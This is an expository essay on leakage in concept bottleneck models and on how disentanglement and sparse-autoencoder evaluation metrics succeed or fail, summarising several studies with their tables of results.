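A concept bottleneck model has one unit for each concept people have labelled, such as "the object is large". It predicts the concepts from an image and then uses only those predictions to do its main task. Someone who spots a wrong concept prediction can correct it by hand, which should improve the final answer. Such corrections rely on each unit containing only its own concept. Researchers call it leakage when a unit also carries other information that helps with the task.

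In Kazhdan and colleagues' experiments on dSprites and Shapes3D, both bottleneck models and weakly supervised VAEs needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before their average accuracy on the concepts exceeded 60%. The paper also tested using 500 labelled images to extract concepts from a network that had already learned a task. This worked for concepts that the task depended on, but accuracy fell as the dependence weakened, possibly because a network trained to name shapes doesn't represent much else. The paper also describes how leakage arises when a network learns the concepts and the task together, but these experiments did not measure it.

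Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, tested whether disentanglement scores can detect leakage. They made an artificial code of five numbers, one for each of five yes-or-no concepts. In the clean version, each number is drawn at random from 0.95 to 1 if its concept is present, and from 0 to 0.05 if not. In the leaky version, they divided each of these ranges into 16 narrow slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so a single number reveals all five.

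| Score | Clean code | Leaky code |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SAP | 0.487 | 0.488 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Oracle impurity score (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The standard scores barely changed. MIG misses the leak because of how mutual information is estimated, not because of how the score is defined. Every number in the leaky code fully identifies every concept, so the exact gap in mutual information between the best and second-best number is zero. But a histogram with 20 equal bins, for example, would put all 16 slots into one bin, which hides the leak. DCI misses it because the predictor can read each concept from that concept's own number without using the leaked copies.

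The researchers proposed the oracle impurity score in the last row. To compute it, they train a small network for every pair of concepts to predict the second concept from the first concept's unit, then compare the result with how well the first concept's true value predicts the second. The true values of correlated concepts already predict each other to some extent, so the score only counts differences from that level.

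Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues adapted dSprites and Shapes3D by defining one yes-or-no concept per factor. On dSprites, they compared two bottleneck models with fairly similar accuracy, one whose units hold probabilities and one whose units can hold any number. Correcting randomly chosen concepts by hand raised the first model's task accuracy but sharply lowered that of the second, which also had the higher impurity score.

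In another experiment, 75% of the dSprites training images had a background colour that matched the correct answer to the task. On images without the coloured backgrounds, the model still recognised the concepts but did much worse on the task. Its concept units had apparently encoded the background too, which measuring concept accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give even clearer examples. They varied how much weight training put on getting the concepts right, then replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values. The last column shows how much accuracy this cost compared with a classifier trained on the true concepts:

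| Dataset | Weight on concepts | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Shapes3D | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Shapes3D | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The two Shapes3D models both appear perfect before intervention. When their predicted concepts are replaced with the true ones, one model loses two-thirds of its accuracy because its final classifier relied on information that the true concepts don't contain.

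To measure this kind of leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare how much a unit reveals about the task with how much its concept should reveal:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the value of its unit, y is the correct answer to the task, I is mutual information, and H is entropy. For example, suppose the answer is "yes" when at least one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time. One true concept provides 38% of the information needed for the answer. If its unit reveals the answer completely, the leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

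They also criticise the oracle impurity score. Models that learn the concepts separately and pass on only a yes or no for each can't leak, yet their scores were well above zero. The score also varied a lot when they recalculated it for the same model. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) shows experimentally that the impurity score can look fine even when a model recognises a concept from the wrong part of the image, so a unit that predicts only its own concept may still use the wrong evidence for it.

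### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Researchers make similar claims about the units of sparse autoencoders in language models. They usually label a unit by reading the passages of text that activate it most, and may then increase its activation to see how the model's output changes. The setting differs from the image benchmarks in several ways:

| | Beta-VAE on dSprites or Shapes3D | Sparse autoencoder on a language model |
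|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Usually ten | Thousands to millions |
| Activity | A continuous value for every image | Only a few units active at a time |
| Known factors | A complete list of five or six | No complete list |
| Missing features | None, since every image has every factor | Most concepts, in most passages |

Some of the problems are nevertheless the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 units each, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Roy and colleagues found similar numbers of dead and specialised units across seeds, but this doesn't show that the same features reappeared.

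Nobody has a full list of a language model's concepts, but researchers can test individual concepts they have labelled. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 labelled datasets to do this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Classifiers that used the units of a sparse autoencoder had no consistent advantage over simple classifiers that used the language model's activations directly. This test measures whether the units are useful for classification, and a unit can represent a real feature without improving a classifier.

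Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders give conflicting results, much as disentanglement scores do. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight kinds of test. Its results show that improving sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, the usual measures, doesn't reliably lead to better results on more practical tests.

Dead units are also common. Roy and colleagues cite reports of them in sparse autoencoders for large language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They also cite a study of models that process both images and text, in which only about 19% of units were both easy to interpret and useful for steering the output. Roy and colleagues expect the collapse to be worse on real data because it was worse on Shapes3D than on dSprites. But they infer this trend from only two datasets, which differ in colour, object size and number of factors.

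Arguably, a method should at least pass a test on data with known factors. If it can't find five properties of a white shape on a black background, we have less reason to trust the labels people give its units in a language model, where errors are much harder to detect. Such tests also take little compute. The leaky code with five numbers required no training, yet it exposed a fault in how researchers calculate MIG.

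The opposing argument is that the settings differ too much for either success or failure to predict anything. Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on dSprites divides the frame into 64 blocks, with one unit per block that switches on when the shape is there. A person could easily read this code. But each unit depends equally on horizontal and vertical position, so the code would score about 0.57 on DCI disentanglement with five factors. MIG would be close to zero for both position factors because many units share the information. These scores would reflect the form of code the metrics expect, not a lack of interpretability.

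Success can be just as misleading. A VAE can do well on the original images because their factors line up with the directions of greatest local variance, but a language model's features may not have a similarly convenient structure.

A minimum test seems easier to justify for scores than for methods. A score meant to detect leakage should detect it in any set of numbers, whether they come from an image model, a language model or a short script, while a method may reasonably depend on structure that only some data have. But even a score that passes the test may not work on other data. Parisini and colleagues measured the correlation between the oracle impurity score and the accuracy lost when they inserted true concepts. With independent concepts on Shapes3D, it was 0.82, almost as high as the 0.84 for their own measure of leakage into the task. On photographs of skin lesions, the correlation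 was −0.06 for the impurity score and 0.49 for their measure.
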